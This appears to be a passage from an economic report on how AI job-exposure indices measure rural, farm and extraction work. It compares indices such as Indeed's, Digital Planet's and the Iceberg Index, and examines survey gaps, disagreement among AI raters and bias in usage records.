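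### Small cities are not all alike

Under this formula, two cities of the same size can have very different scores. Using the five groups from the example, suppose that a college town has 55 percent of its jobs in management and professional work, 20 percent in offices, 15 percent in care and 10 percent in production. It scores 0.44, higher than the metropolitan area in the example. A factory town with 40 percent of its jobs in production and transport, 25 percent in management and professional work, 17 percent each in offices and care, and 1 percent in farming scores 0.32, almost the same as the rural area.

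The published rankings show a similar split. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job-search company's research arm, scored 386 metropolitan areas in 2026. It rated almost 2,900 workplace skills by how much generative AI could change them, calculated the share of exposed skills in each sector, and weighted the sectors by their share of each area's job advertisements over the 12 months to May 2026. Lexington Park, Maryland, home to a naval air station that tests new military technology, scores about 50, the same as Los Angeles and close to San Francisco's 53. Gadsden, Alabama, Kankakee, Illinois, and Williamsport, Pennsylvania, each score about 41 because many of their advertised jobs are in manufacturing, health care and retail.

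Indeed's scores average 44 and range from about 40 to 60. The least exposed metropolitan area is only about 4 points below average, while San Jose, at 59, is 15 points above. A few technology and defense centers stand out, but the gaps between most other places are probably too small to mean much. Indeed gives all jobs in a sector the same score, and it uses advertised jobs, which may differ from the jobs people already hold.

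Digital Planet goes beyond exposure and projects the share of jobs AI could eliminate over two to five years. The researchers start with records of what people ask Claude and Copilot to do. They assume that AI already automates 25 percent of the most vulnerable tasks and that all tasks will follow the same upward curve from their current levels. They then estimate job losses from a past relationship between tasks and employment. The projection leaves out any new jobs that AI creates. It also reduces the losses for physically active work, which partly explains the low projections for factory and farm towns.

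The American AI Jobs Risk Index, described in The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*, ranks 530 metropolitan and nonmetropolitan areas. San Jose has the highest projected loss of any metropolitan area, at 9.9 percent of jobs. The college towns of Boulder, Ann Arbor and Ithaca are in the top 25, and the state capitals Tallahassee and Olympia are among the smaller cities with high projected losses. Places with the lowest projected losses include Kokomo, Indiana, a center of car-parts manufacturing, and Enid, Oklahoma.

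Many of these high-risk cities are midsize metros rather than small ones. Boulder, Ann Arbor, Tallahassee and Olympia each have about 290,000 to 390,000 people, which puts them in USDA's middle size class for metropolitan areas. Ithaca, with about 105,000, is a small metro, as are Kokomo and Enid.

Digital Planet's projections by industry help explain the ranking.

| Industry | Projected share of jobs lost (%) |
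|---|---|
| Information | 18.3 |
| Education | 8.3 |
| Government, excluding state and local schools and hospitals and the Postal Service | 7.8 |
| Manufacturing | 4.3 |
| Health care and social assistance | 3.6 |
| Mining, oil and gas | 3.5 |
| Agriculture, forestry, fishing | 1.1 |

Across all industries, the projected loss is about 6 percent. Education and government are above that, so a city that depends on a university or state government ranks high even if it has few technology companies. Manufacturing and health care are below it. By these figures, a rural county whose largest employers are its school district and county offices could face a higher loss than a neighboring county that depends on a factory, though national averages for education and government may not fit small rural offices.

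### A map that puts South Dakota above California

One US index gives noticeably different results. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of wages that comes from skills AI tools can perform. It matches more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills that 923 occupations require. Because its scores are percentages of wages, a job that pays $100,000 counts twice as much as one that pays $50,000.

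Chopra and colleagues publish two versions of their index. The narrow version covers only computing and technology occupations, which account for 2.2 percent of US wage value. Washington state scores highest, at 4.2 percent, followed by Virginia and California. The broad version extends the method to administrative, financial and professional work and averages 11.7 percent. South Dakota, North Carolina and Utah score higher than California on this version. Tennessee scores 1.3 percent on the narrow version and 11.6 percent on the broad one, largely because factories and their suppliers also employ accountants, schedulers and office staff.

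Weighting by wages cannot explain the reversal by itself. In the five-group example, suppose that managers and professionals earn $90,000, production and office workers $45,000, and farm and care workers $40,000. Weighting by wages raises the rural score from 0.31 to 0.35 and the metropolitan score from 0.41 to 0.44, which narrows the gap slightly but does not reverse it.

The larger cause is probably which jobs score high. Chopra and colleagues point to the concentration of finance and administrative work in states such as Delaware and Utah, compared with California's more varied workforce. They also don't make clear whether the broad version includes technology jobs. If it doesn't, the comparison leaves out much of California's most exposed work.

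These are also state averages, which show little about rural counties. South Dakota's banks, for example, cluster in Sioux Falls, its largest city, so the state could score high while its farming counties score low. The index also excludes robots.

There is less evidence for the broad version, which produces the unusual map, than for the narrow one. Chopra and colleagues compared the narrow version with records of Claude use and found that 69 percent of states fell into the same tier, out of three, on both measures. They did not make that comparison for the broad version. The index is still a useful reminder that places without a technology industry can have a lot of exposed office work.

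### Where people work and where they live

A local exposure score, like a rural employment figure, depends on whether researchers count a county's jobs or its residents. Brookings and Digital Planet use a government survey of employers, so they score jobs. Yao and Shanoyan use a household survey, so they score residents. The OECD uses household surveys for Europe and the employer survey for US metropolitan areas.

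The difference can be large in a county with many commuters. Suppose the jobs in a rural county score 0.30 on average, but 24 percent of the county's residents commute to city jobs that average 0.45. If the other residents hold typical local jobs, the residents' score is 0.24 × 0.45 + 0.76 × 0.30, or about 0.34. Scoring the county by its residents' jobs instead of the jobs located there raises its score by almost as much as the gap Brookings found between metropolitan and nonmetropolitan areas.

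Counts of residents and counts of jobs should differ most in the outer counties of metropolitan areas, which may look rural to the people who live there. The difference is limited in nonmetropolitan counties, because the federal definition classes the counties with the heaviest commuting as metropolitan.

Luxembourg may show the same effect. It is the only EU country where the OECD expects workers in rural areas to be more exposed than those in towns and suburbs. The country is small enough that people can live in a village and work at a bank in the capital, and a household survey would count them as rural.

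A county should count residents to estimate how many households could see their income change, and jobs to estimate which local employers might cut or add staff.

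## How far can a rural exposure figure be trusted?

The finding that rural areas are less exposed than cities is more reliable than any estimate of the size of the gap, and the score of a single rural county is the least reliable of the three. Brookings puts the gap in the United States at 5 points out of 100. Researchers can introduce errors of a few points when they count workers, estimate which jobs they hold, assume that each job is the same everywhere and rate its tasks. Some of these errors make rural areas look more exposed than they are, and others less.

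### Workers missing from the count

The government's employer survey, which Brookings and Digital Planet use, covers only wage and salary workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates*. It excludes the self-employed, unpaid family workers and most of agriculture, though it includes logging and firms that provide services to crop and livestock farms. A farm's owner, a spouse who keeps its books unpaid and its hired hands are therefore all missing.

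Leaving out hired hands makes rural areas look more exposed, because field and livestock work scores low on the language-model indices. The effect of leaving out farm operators is less certain. The rural area in the five-group example scored 0.31. Suppose that the operators missing from its data make up 10 percent of the full workforce:

corrected score = 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × operators' score

The rural figure falls to 0.29 if farm operators score 0.10 and rises to 0.33 if they score 0.50. The direction depends on whether an operator's job is mostly physical work or mostly planning, buying and paperwork. The correction for rural America as a whole would be smaller, about 0.01 either way, because farm jobs are less than 6 percent of nonmetropolitan employment.

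The Bureau plans to fill part of this gap. *Non-Substantive Change Request* (Desgrosseilliers, 2026), a memo seeking approval from the Office of Management and Budget, proposes adding 14 farm and forestry industries to the survey from May 2026. The change depends on an agreement with the Department of Agriculture, which has ended its own farm labor survey. Each year's estimates pool six half-yearly rounds, so the May 2029 figures would be the first based entirely on rounds that include farms. The survey would still count only employers' staff, so it would add hired workers but not self-employed operators. AmericanHort (2026), a trade association for plant growers, supports the change but warns that many farms have no payroll staff and some still keep paper records.

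Other federal counts have gaps too. According to the Congressional Research Service, a count based on unemployment insurance records generally includes farm workers, except those on the smallest farms, but in many states it omits foreign farm workers on temporary H-2A visas.

### Small samples

The Bureau publishes employer survey figures for about 530 areas, but none for single counties. The 1,958 nonmetropolitan counties are grouped into the areas that aren't metropolitan, so each of those areas usually covers many counties. Large employers are also more likely than small ones to receive the survey. When an employer does not receive it or does not answer, the Bureau predicts its staff from five to ten similar employers that did, matched by industry, location, ownership and size. The method is reasonable, but it probably makes an unusual rural employer look typical.

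County scores usually require a household survey, which may reach very few people in a small county. Suppose a survey reaches 150 workers in the rural area from the example, where 40 percent of people have professional, managerial or office jobs. By chance alone, the survey could easily put that share anywhere from 32 to 48 percent. Those jobs score about 0.38 higher than the rest on average, so the county's score could be 0.03 too high or too low. A measured difference of 5 points between two counties might therefore be due to chance.

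Yao and Shanoyan reduce this problem by scoring broad occupation groups, which have larger samples, but broad groups introduce other errors. The federal classification puts farmers and ranchers among managers, so an index with one score for all managers would give a rancher the same score as a bank executive. This is the case in the example where the rural figure rises to 0.33.

The correlation of 0.93 between Yao and Shanoyan's state scores and a task-based measure is little help in checking their county scores, because rural errors can nearly disappear in a state average. Suppose 80 percent of a state's workers are in metropolitan areas that score 0.41 and 20 percent are in rural counties that score 0.31, so the state scores 0.39. If a faulty measure gave every rural county 0.26, the state would still score 0.38. If it scored half the rural workers 0.05 too high and the other half 0.05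 too low, the state score would not change. A correlation is also unaffected by any error that is the same in every state. Testing the county scores would require good occupation data for at least a sample of rural counties.

Estimates of AI use have the same weakness. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates use by county from Microsoft's records. Because samples are small and internet addresses give users' locations imprecisely, its statistical model borrows information from neighboring counties. This makes the estimates steadier but tends to pull the estimate for an unusual place, such as a college town surrounded by farms, toward those of its neighbors.

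### The same job in different places

An index based on O\*NET gives an occupation the same score everywhere, but job advertisements suggest that the work varies with the size of the labor market. In *The Geography of Job Tasks*, Atalay, Sotelo and Tannenbaum (2024) counted words that describe different kinds of tasks in 6.3 million US advertisements from 2012 to 2017. They compared commuting zones, which are groups of counties that form one labor market.

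Job advertisements in the largest tenth of labor markets mention more analytic work than those in the smallest tenth, by 0.30 standard deviations, and less routine manual work, by 0.18. The analytic difference mostly reflects the different occupations found in large cities, but 16 percent of it remains when Atalay and colleagues compare jobs in the same detailed occupation. For routine manual work, 53 percent remains. A financial analyst in Lincoln, Nebraska, may therefore do less analysis than one in New York, in which case a national average would overstate the Lincoln job's exposure.

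These percentages allow a rough estimate of the error. If an index shows a 5-point gap in exposure between rural and metropolitan areas, the true gap is about 1 point wider if differences in exposure follow the pattern for analytic work, and nearly 6 points wider, or about double, if they follow the pattern for routine manual work. The estimate is rough because the advertisements predate ChatGPT and nobody rated them for exposure to language models.

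Atalay and colleagues also found that workers in small markets are less specialized. A wider mix of tasks could raise or lower an exposure score. The invented municipal clerk from the earlier example scored 5 out of 10, or 0.5. If a clerk in a smaller town also writes grant applications, a core task that a chatbot alone could speed up, the score rises to 7 out of 12, or 0.58. If the extra core task is reading water meters, the score falls to 5 out of 12, or 0.42.

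Nursing shows a similar pattern. *Rural healthcare professionals' participation in Medical Assistance in Dying (MAiD)*, a Canadian study, describes nursing as more generalized in smaller rural hospitals. Nurses interviewed for *Facilitators, Barriers, and Educational Preparedness of Early-Career Nursing Graduates Entering Practice* also described general practice as typical of small hospitals, though some larger rural hospitals had specialized units. Neither study measured how much of the extra work AI could do. A nurse who cares for both heart patients and dying patients may do more kinds of hands-on work without doing more paperwork.

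Jobs with the same title can differ widely in exposure, even within one employer. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) scored British Civil Service job advertisements and found that 61 percent of the variation in exposure was between roles in the same department, profession and grade. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* found that advertisements for senior jobs tend to be more exposed than those for junior jobs in the same occupation. If the senior posts are mostly at city headquarters, a national average for the occupation overstates exposure at rural branch offices.

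O\*NET cannot show any of this, and its national averages are also uncertain. Atalay and colleagues cite an estimate that it has about 39 respondents for each question about an occupation. *AI Exposure and the Labor Market* outlines a possible solution, which is to separately score each job description that people give in their own words in the Census Bureau's household survey. Two clerks in different places could then get different scores.

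### Which AI does the rating

Many studies use the task ratings that GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues, and newer studies often have a newer AI model rate the tasks again. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) tested how much the choice of model matters by giving three models the same rubric and tasks. The highest-scoring model's average exposure score was 3.6 times that of the lowest, and some pairs of models gave matching labels on only 57 percent of tasks.

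Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that AI could affect 14 to 51 percent of the average job's tasks, and that 3 to 51 percent of occupations are at high risk, depending on which AI model does the rating. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

The choice of model also affected an estimate of AI's effect on local employment. Yin and colleagues used a standard method that compares how employment changed in more and less exposed places. Counties with higher exposure had significantly worse employment under one model's ratings, but under another's the relationship was positive and not distinguishable from zero. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* identifies the two sets of ratings as the original ones and Gemini's. Most counties have similar exposure scores, so fairly small changes in how a model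 rates common occupations can probably change their ranking.

Other researchers have found much closer agreement between AI raters. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scored occupations on how feasible it is to train AI to do their tasks by trial and error. Scores from three recent models correlated at about 0.97, and average scores ranged only from 29 to 33 out of 100. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, measured agreement among 14 models on language-model exposure at 0.81, where 1 would be perfect.

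*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) helps explain the conflicting results. Its nine AI raters ranked jobs in broadly similar order but gave them different scores. Average exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46 across raters, and the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1 percent to 38 percent. Counts of workers above a threshold, such as the OECD's, are therefore especially uncertain. For this reason, *Nine Raters, One Index* uses each job's rank instead of its raw score.

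This disagreement makes the size of the rural gap uncertain, but its direction is less uncertain. In the five-group example, a rater that halved every score would also halve the gap, from 0.10 to 0.05. A rater that added 0.10 to every score would raise the rural figure to 0.41 and leave the gap unchanged. To reverse the gap, a rater would have to score farm, factory and care work above most office and professional work. All three models in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* scored computing highest, office work second and construction lowest.

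AI models can agree closely and still be wrong, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes about jobs. Northwestern quotes Yin and colleagues as calling the approach "circular", since researchers are using a technology to measure its own reach. AI models may have little information about what a county road clerk does, for example, and may all misjudge the job in the same way.

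### Whose conversations count

Records of AI use don't rely on a model's estimate of what it can do, but they depend on who uses the product. Yin and Ogut (2026) found in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical work accounts for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business use, but only 3.4 percent of US jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs but account for 0.7 percent of the conversations.

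An index built from Claude's records probably makes rural areas look less exposed than they are. Cooks and cashiers may be missing from the records only because they have no access to AI at work or have never tried it. Yin and Ogut estimate that the workers in the records are more urban, better educated and better paid than the workforce as a whole. They infer this from the occupations in the records, not from information about individual users.

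Yin and Ogut also recalculated Anthropic's observed-exposure measure as if Claude's users had the same mix of occupations as the US workforce. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers moved to the top of the ranking, replacing statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries. Small towns have plenty of clerks and cashiers and few actuaries, so the recalculated index would probably show a smaller gap between rural and urban areas, although they did not calculate exposure by place.

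The recalculation also weakened the link between exposure and jobs. With the original measure, more exposed workers had slightly lower employment after 2022. The recalculation shrank this estimate by 93 percent, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero. With the measure based on Microsoft Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely, the estimate shrank by 42 percent and remained statistically significant.

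This correction may go too far. If programmers use Claude heavily because it is especially good at programming, their large share of conversations partly reflects real exposure, and reweighting removes that along with the bias. The truth probably lies between the original and recalculated measures, which Yin and Ogut treat as the ends of a range.

Sorting conversations into tasks is another source of error. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares a representative survey of US workers, who were asked which of their tasks they use AI for, with published records from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. OpenAI's researchers classified more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task.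 A lawyer's edits to a contract and a nurse's edits to a discharge note may be put in the same general category. This makes the scores of individual occupations less accurate, but its effect on the rural figure is unclear.

Some indices, including Anthropic's, combine usage records with the 2023 task ratings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that such a score is not independent evidence of how many people have adopted AI. If the score agrees with the ratings, that is partly because it includes them.

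### Do the scores measure AI or desk work?

The two best-known exposure indices may mostly measure how much thinking a job requires. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compared them with indices of cognitive and manual work across 773 occupations.

| Index | Correlation with cognitive work | Correlation with manual work |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | +0.85 | −0.91 |
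| Eloundou and colleagues (GPT-4 ratings) | +0.70 | −0.83 |

The two indices also correlate with each other at 0.86. Michael Webb's patent-based score is almost unrelated to either and only weakly related to cognitive work, though Rai notes that nobody has tested whether it measures AI exposure correctly.

A good index should show some of this overlap, since language models work with language and information. But the overlap limits what a rural figure can explain, because rural areas had fewer desk jobs long before AI. If employers cut white-collar hiring because of high interest rates, for example, cities would do worse than less exposed rural counties, and a researcher could mistake the difference for an effect of AI.

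The indices may also be wrong about which desk jobs are most at risk. The labor economist Gad Levanon compared them with federal employment data for 2025, which show clerical and sales jobs falling sharply while much professional and managerial work grew faster. The correlation between exposure and job growth was weakly positive for one index (0.28) and almost zero for the other (0.05). This does not prove the indices wrong, because exposure is not a forecast of job loss. But if clerical work is more vulnerable than professional work, rural areas are less sheltered than their scores suggest, because their low scores come mainly from having fewer managers and professionals.

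In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) warn that policy studies often use the 2023 task ratings without mentioning their age or that they are based on American jobs. Researchers who apply the ratings abroad treat a clerk's job in a Mexican village as if it were the same as an American clerk's.

Updating the ratings would raise scores almost everywhere, but it could widen or narrow the rural gap. Bick and colleagues found that AI use across occupations correlated at only 0.21 with the low version of the Eloundou score, which excludes tasks needing extra software, and at 0.70 with the high version, which counts them in full. This suggests that people now use AI for many of the tasks that seemed to need special software in 2023. Counting those tasks in full would probably widen the gap, because they are common in office and professional jobs. AI that can interpret photographs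 or control machines would narrow it by raising the scores of physical jobs.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) introduces an index that researchers can update as AI improves. An AI model rates each task after looking up evidence of what current systems can do. The index is then adjusted to match records of Claude use, so it may share those records' bias toward the occupations of Claude's users.

### What supports the indices

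The best evidence for the indices is that they roughly predict who uses AI. Bick and colleagues surveyed almost 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. Across occupations, AI use correlated at 0.73 with the Felten score, 0.63 with the middle version of the Eloundou score and 0.48 with Webb's. The Felten score explains about half of the variation in AI use between occupations, so it must measure something relevant to AI, although an index of desk work alone might also do fairly well.

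Different methods also rank occupations in broadly similar order. The exposure scores in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* have a correlation of 0.79 with the Felten index, even though they come from Chinese job advertisements and AI raters, while Felten's come from an American survey about abilities. Yin and Ogut report correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 among rankings from five releases of Claude usage data. However, 42 percent of occupations changed quartile between the first release and the fifth. Yin still considers exposure measures useful in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), and recommends that researchers publish a range of estimates.

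Predictions for particular occupations can be far off. Bick and colleagues used the Eloundou scores to predict the share of workers in each occupation who use AI, and the table shows some of the largest errors.

| Occupation | Predicted share using AI at work (%) | Actual share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54 | 8 |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61 | 17 |
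| Bank tellers | 52 | 18 |
| Construction equipment operators | 20 | 61 |
| Industrial electrical and electronics repairers | 34 | 73 |
| Special education teachers | 39 | 71 |

Some of these figures may rest on as few as 20 respondents, and chance plays a larger part in the largest errors. Still, the scores overpredict AI use in clerical jobs as a group. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, standardized procedures and limited technical skills may hold back use in offices, while workers with more autonomy can try AI when they like. If so, a town whose exposed jobs are mostly at clinic front desks and bank counters may see less AI use than its score implies, and its repair shops may see more than expected.

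In the same survey, a worker's detailed occupation explains less than 20 percent of the variation in who uses AI, so most of the variation is between people in the same occupation. Exposure scores explain less than 10 percent. Bick and colleagues found that some workers use AI across many of their tasks while others doing the same tasks use it for none, and that age, sex, race and education account for little of the difference. They suggest that experience matters, because people who learn to use AI for one task tend to try it on others. Two counties with the same jobs and the same exposure score could therefore differ widely in how much their workers use AI.

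## Do the indices misstate the effects on agriculture and extraction?

Language models can do little of a fruit picker's or a roof bolter's work, so the very low scores for those jobs are fair measures of what chatbots can do. The scores are misleading as forecasts for a whole farm or oilfield. The language-model indices leave out robots and sensors, and they give low scores to some control-room jobs that AI may be able to learn. Local figures also tend to miss the paperwork that farm owners do themselves.

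### Farm work, task by task

Most farms combine hand labor, machine work, monitoring and office work, and AI affects each of them differently.

| Work | What language models can do | What takes robots or sensors | How language-model indices treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, pruning, weeding, milking, handling animals | Translate instructions, answer questions | Nearly all of it | Scores near zero |
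| Driving tractors, sprayers and combines | Explain a fault code or a manual | Steering, spraying, harvesting | No exposed tasks for equipment operators |
| Checking crops, soil and animals | Suggest causes for a problem the farmer describes | Cameras, drones, soil probes, electronic tags | Mostly zero, as part of physical jobs |
| Records, marketing, finance, compliance | Draft, summarize, compare and calculate | Very little | High scores for office jobs, but few farms have one |

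Growers may have to log pesticide use, apply for crop insurance, compare grain bids and prepare cash-flow forecasts for a bank, and a chatbot can help with all of these tasks. A large farm may have a bookkeeper do this work, and the indices give bookkeepers high scores. On a family farm the operator does it, and the federal employer survey leaves operators out, so the farm work most open to language models adds almost nothing to a county's score.

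Farmers expect AI to help more with management than with production. Langemeier and Colussi (2026), in *Farmer Sentiment Rises Again in August as Future Expectations Improve*, asked 402 US farmers which skill AI could improve most. The most common answers were strategic planning (32 percent) and financial management (28 percent), while 18 percent chose production. Strategic planning was also the skill farmers most often said their own farm needed to improve.

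### What inventors are building for farms

*Sensing, Thinking, Doing* (Onel, Brito and colleagues, 2025) sorts farm AI by the human ability it imitates. Perception systems interpret the physical world, as when a camera spots weeds or diseased leaves. Cognition systems predict and plan, for example by forecasting yields or scheduling irrigation. Execution systems, such as berry-picking robots, do physical work.

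Onel and colleagues examined more than 5 million US patents granted from 2003 to 2023, picked out those that farms were most likely to use, and classified the fifth of patents with the strongest signs of AI as AI patents. Cognition accounts for 68 percent of AI activity in the farm patents, perception for 21 percent and execution for 11 percent. Language processing, the technology that most exposure indices rate, makes up only 3.4 percent. The execution share probably understates automation, because the cognition group includes "planning and control" (44 percent of the total), and some of those patents cover systems that guide machines through a field.

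AI patents for farming grew by 237 percent from the decade ending in 2012 to the period from 2013 to 2023, while other farm patents grew by 97 percent. Nearly all of the AI patents concern crops. Their number rose from 1,065 to 4,756, while AI patents for livestock and fish farming rose from 72 to 208. Onel and colleagues describe execution as the fastest-growing kind over the last decade, but in their comparison of the two periods it grew by 151 percent, more slowly than the other two kinds. It is therefore unclear from the patents whether robots are catching up with planning software.

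They also show only what companies hope to sell. Farms may take a long time to buy it, or never do so.

### What farms use today

Estimates of the share of farmers who use AI range from 14 to 75 percent. The low figure comes from a survey of more than 1,400 farmers in the United States and Canada by Bushel (2026), a farm software company. Another 11 percent weren't sure whether they used it, according to AG Information Network of the West's *Farmers Are Using AI* (2026). *AI Use Grows Among Farmers, but Trust Remains Low* (Burnette, 2026) reports that 23 percent of North American farmers use generative AI for farm tasks.

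The high figure comes from the agricultural marketing firm MorganMyers. AgWired's *MorganMyers Surveys AI Use on the Farm* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the farmers and ranchers surveyed have used tools like ChatGPT for their operations, including those who tried one only once. News accounts differ on weekly use. AgWired reports nearly half of that 75 percent, or a little over a third of all respondents, while Iowa Capital Dispatch's *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields* reports 48 percent of all respondents. Even the lower figure is far above Bushel's. Wording probably explains some of the gap, since a farmer who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a letter may not think of it as an AI tool "on the farm".

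The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use among all US businesses was 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on the same federal survey, reports much lower use in agriculture, transportation and construction than in information, finance and professional services.

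Farms use AI most for office work. Bushel found that, among larger farms using AI, 50 percent use it for business or financial analysis and 25 percent for predicting yields or for agronomy. In a Purdue University survey described in AgFunderNews' *Many growers still find 'no meaningful benefit' from AI use*, 52 percent of 400 farmers saw no meaningful benefit from AI and data-driven tools. Only 24 percent of the farmers MorganMyers surveyed fully or somewhat trusted AI's recommendations about their business.

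Data on automation in the field are older and cover more than AI. USDA's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) counts farms that use "precision agriculture", which includes satellite-guided steering, drones, electronic animal tags and robotic milking. The share was 22 percent in 2025, down from 27 percent in 2023. Farmers rarely remove a guidance system two years after buying it, so some of the drop is probably sampling error.

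Adoption also varies widely by state. Half of North Dakota's farms use precision agriculture, as do 42 percent of Iowa's, but only 4 percent of West Virginia's. USDA counts any place that sells, or normally would sell, $1,000 of produce a year as a farm, so a hobby orchard counts as much as a 5,000-acre grain operation in the national figure. The share of farmland under these systems is probably much higher than 22 percent.

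### Robots and scarce workers

A farm robot's effect on employment depends on whether the farm could have hired people instead. Onel and colleagues note that US agriculture still relies on migrant and manual labor, and that some crops go unharvested because of labor shortages or low prices.

Suppose an orchard needs 40 pickers and can find only 30, so a quarter of its fruit rots. If the grower buys robots that do the work of 10 people, nobody loses a job and the packing house has more fruit to pack. If the robots are cheaper than people and the grower buys enough for the whole harvest, 30 pickers lose their work. The pickers' exposure score is near zero in both cases.

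Many pickers are migrants, some of them on seasonal H-2A visas. If robots replaced them, much of the income loss would fall on workers who had left the county, and local unemployment might not rise. Landlords and grocers would still lose customers during the harvest.

Onel and colleagues consider the overall effect on farm employment ambiguous. Robots and cameras can take over picking and inspection, while planning software may make workers more productive and create demand for people who can interpret its recommendations. Robots also require skilled operators and technicians, and a county that trains or attracts them would recover some of the wages lost in the fields.

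### Mining, oil and gas

Extraction companies employ field crews, people who run equipment from a control room, and office staff such as maintenance planners, geologists and engineers. Exposure scores differ widely among these groups. Many field crew jobs have no exposed tasks in the Eloundou ratings. Maintenance planners work with text and data all day, scheduling repairs, ordering parts and writing work orders, and language models can help with most of this work.

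The zero score for field crews is accurate for language models but does not measure exposure to other machines. Wellhead pumpers, for example, drive from well to well to read gauges and adjust equipment, and sensors that transmit the readings would remove many of those trips. Michael Webb's robot score may also miss such changes because, as Sartor and colleagues point out, it reflects the robots of past decades, which repeated programmed movements in orderly settings such as assembly lines. Mines and oilfields are seldom orderly, so Webb's score could be too low for these jobs. The newer robot scores from Sartor and colleagues are high for operators of some mining machines.

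Occupations with high language-model exposure tend to have better working conditions, but *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* shows that much of this relationship disappears after accounting for how physically demanding the jobs are. With the full set of controls, the remaining link was indistinguishable from zero. A miner's low score mostly reflects the physical nature of mining, so we can't conclude from it that AI leaves dangerous work alone.

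The Dallas Fed, which covers Texas, northern Louisiana and southern New Mexico, surveys energy executives every quarter and has the best figures on AI in oil and gas. Axios (2024) reported that in an earlier round of the survey, over a quarter of firms used AI and another 24 percent planned to within a year, mostly firms producing more than 10,000 barrels a day.

In December 2025 the bank asked producers how much AI would lower their break-even price, the oil price at which a new well pays for itself, over the next five years.

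| Expected reduction per barrel | Large producers (%) | Small producers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 70 |
| Up to $1 | 38 | 11 |
| $1.01 to $2 | 25 | 8 |
| $2.01 to $3 | 0 | 11 |
| $4.01 to $5 | 13 | 0 |

Only eight large producers answered, so each accounts for about 13 percentage points. The expected savings are small next to ordinary market swings. The average price firms used for planning fell from $68 a barrel in 2025 to $59 for 2026, and a $2 saving would offset less than a quarter of that drop.

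One executive told the bank that AI had lowered the cost of wells through "broad productivity gains across our office", with staff finishing tasks faster and using AI to review documents. This fits the indices, which rate desk work as the exposed work. Among executives, 57 percent expected to have the same number of workers a year later, 20 percent expected more and 23 percent fewer. Oil prices were falling, so these expectations are weak evidence of AI's effect on employment.

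### An index of what AI could learn

Control-room jobs show most clearly how a different index can change the answer. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, by Philip Moreira Tomei and Bouke Klein Teeselink, rates all 17,951 tasks in O\*NET on how well developers could train AI to do them through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a score for each attempt steers it toward better ones. Much recent progress in AI has come from this method, so Tomei and Klein Teeselink present their index as a guide to where AI will improve next.

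They built the scores in three steps, with an AI model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as the rater:

1. The rater decides whether someone could do the task mainly by digital means. If the task needs a body, it scores zero. This rules out 43.9 percent of tasks.
2. Each remaining task gets eight ratings from 1 to 10. They cover how easily someone could check the result, how cheaply developers could simulate the setting, whether the needed information exists in digital form, how much the task varies, how many decisions follow from one another, how quickly feedback arrives, whether software can operate the tools directly, and whether the task leaves something to inspect.
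3. The ratings become a score from 0 to 100, and an occupation's score is the average across its tasks, with more weight on important ones.

task score = (average rating − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

Suppose a gas plant operator's task of watching pressures on a screen and adjusting the flow gets eight ratings of 8, 7, 7, 5, 6, 8, 5 and 6 (invented for this example). They average 6.5, which gives the task a score of 61. If the job has four equally important tasks, two like this one and two that involve walking the plant and turning valves by hand, which score zero, the job scores about 31, just above the median occupation's 28.9.

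Farming, fishing and forestry jobs average 11 on the reinforcement learning index, and agricultural equipment operators score zero, so the index agrees with the older ones on hands-on work. It differs most usefully for 48 occupations that score above the median for reinforcement learning and below it on the Eloundou ratings. The largest group among them monitors and controls equipment, and includes gas plant operators, power plant operators and railroad conductors. A language-model index rates these jobs low because they involve little text. They score higher for reinforcement learning because their instruments give immediate feedback, a developer could check the results, and the operator chooses from a limited set of actions.

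The occupations that the older ratings miss in this way hold 3.3 percent of the 93.7 million positions in the researchers' workforce data. They pay about $76,000 a year, compared with an average of $94,000, and 23 percent of these positions are in nonmetropolitan areas, compared with 19 percent of all positions.

However, switching to this index barely changes the difference in exposure between metropolitan and nonmetropolitan areas. By the Eloundou ratings, about 76 percent of nonmetropolitan positions and 82 percent of metropolitan ones are in occupations scoring above the median. By the reinforcement-learning index, the shares are about 75 and 79 percent, so the gap narrows by roughly one point. The true figures could differ, because the data come from public professional profiles, which managers and office workers are more likely to have than farmhands or miners. Still, a town with a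 gas plant or a power station may be more exposed than its score suggests, even if rural areas as a whole are not.

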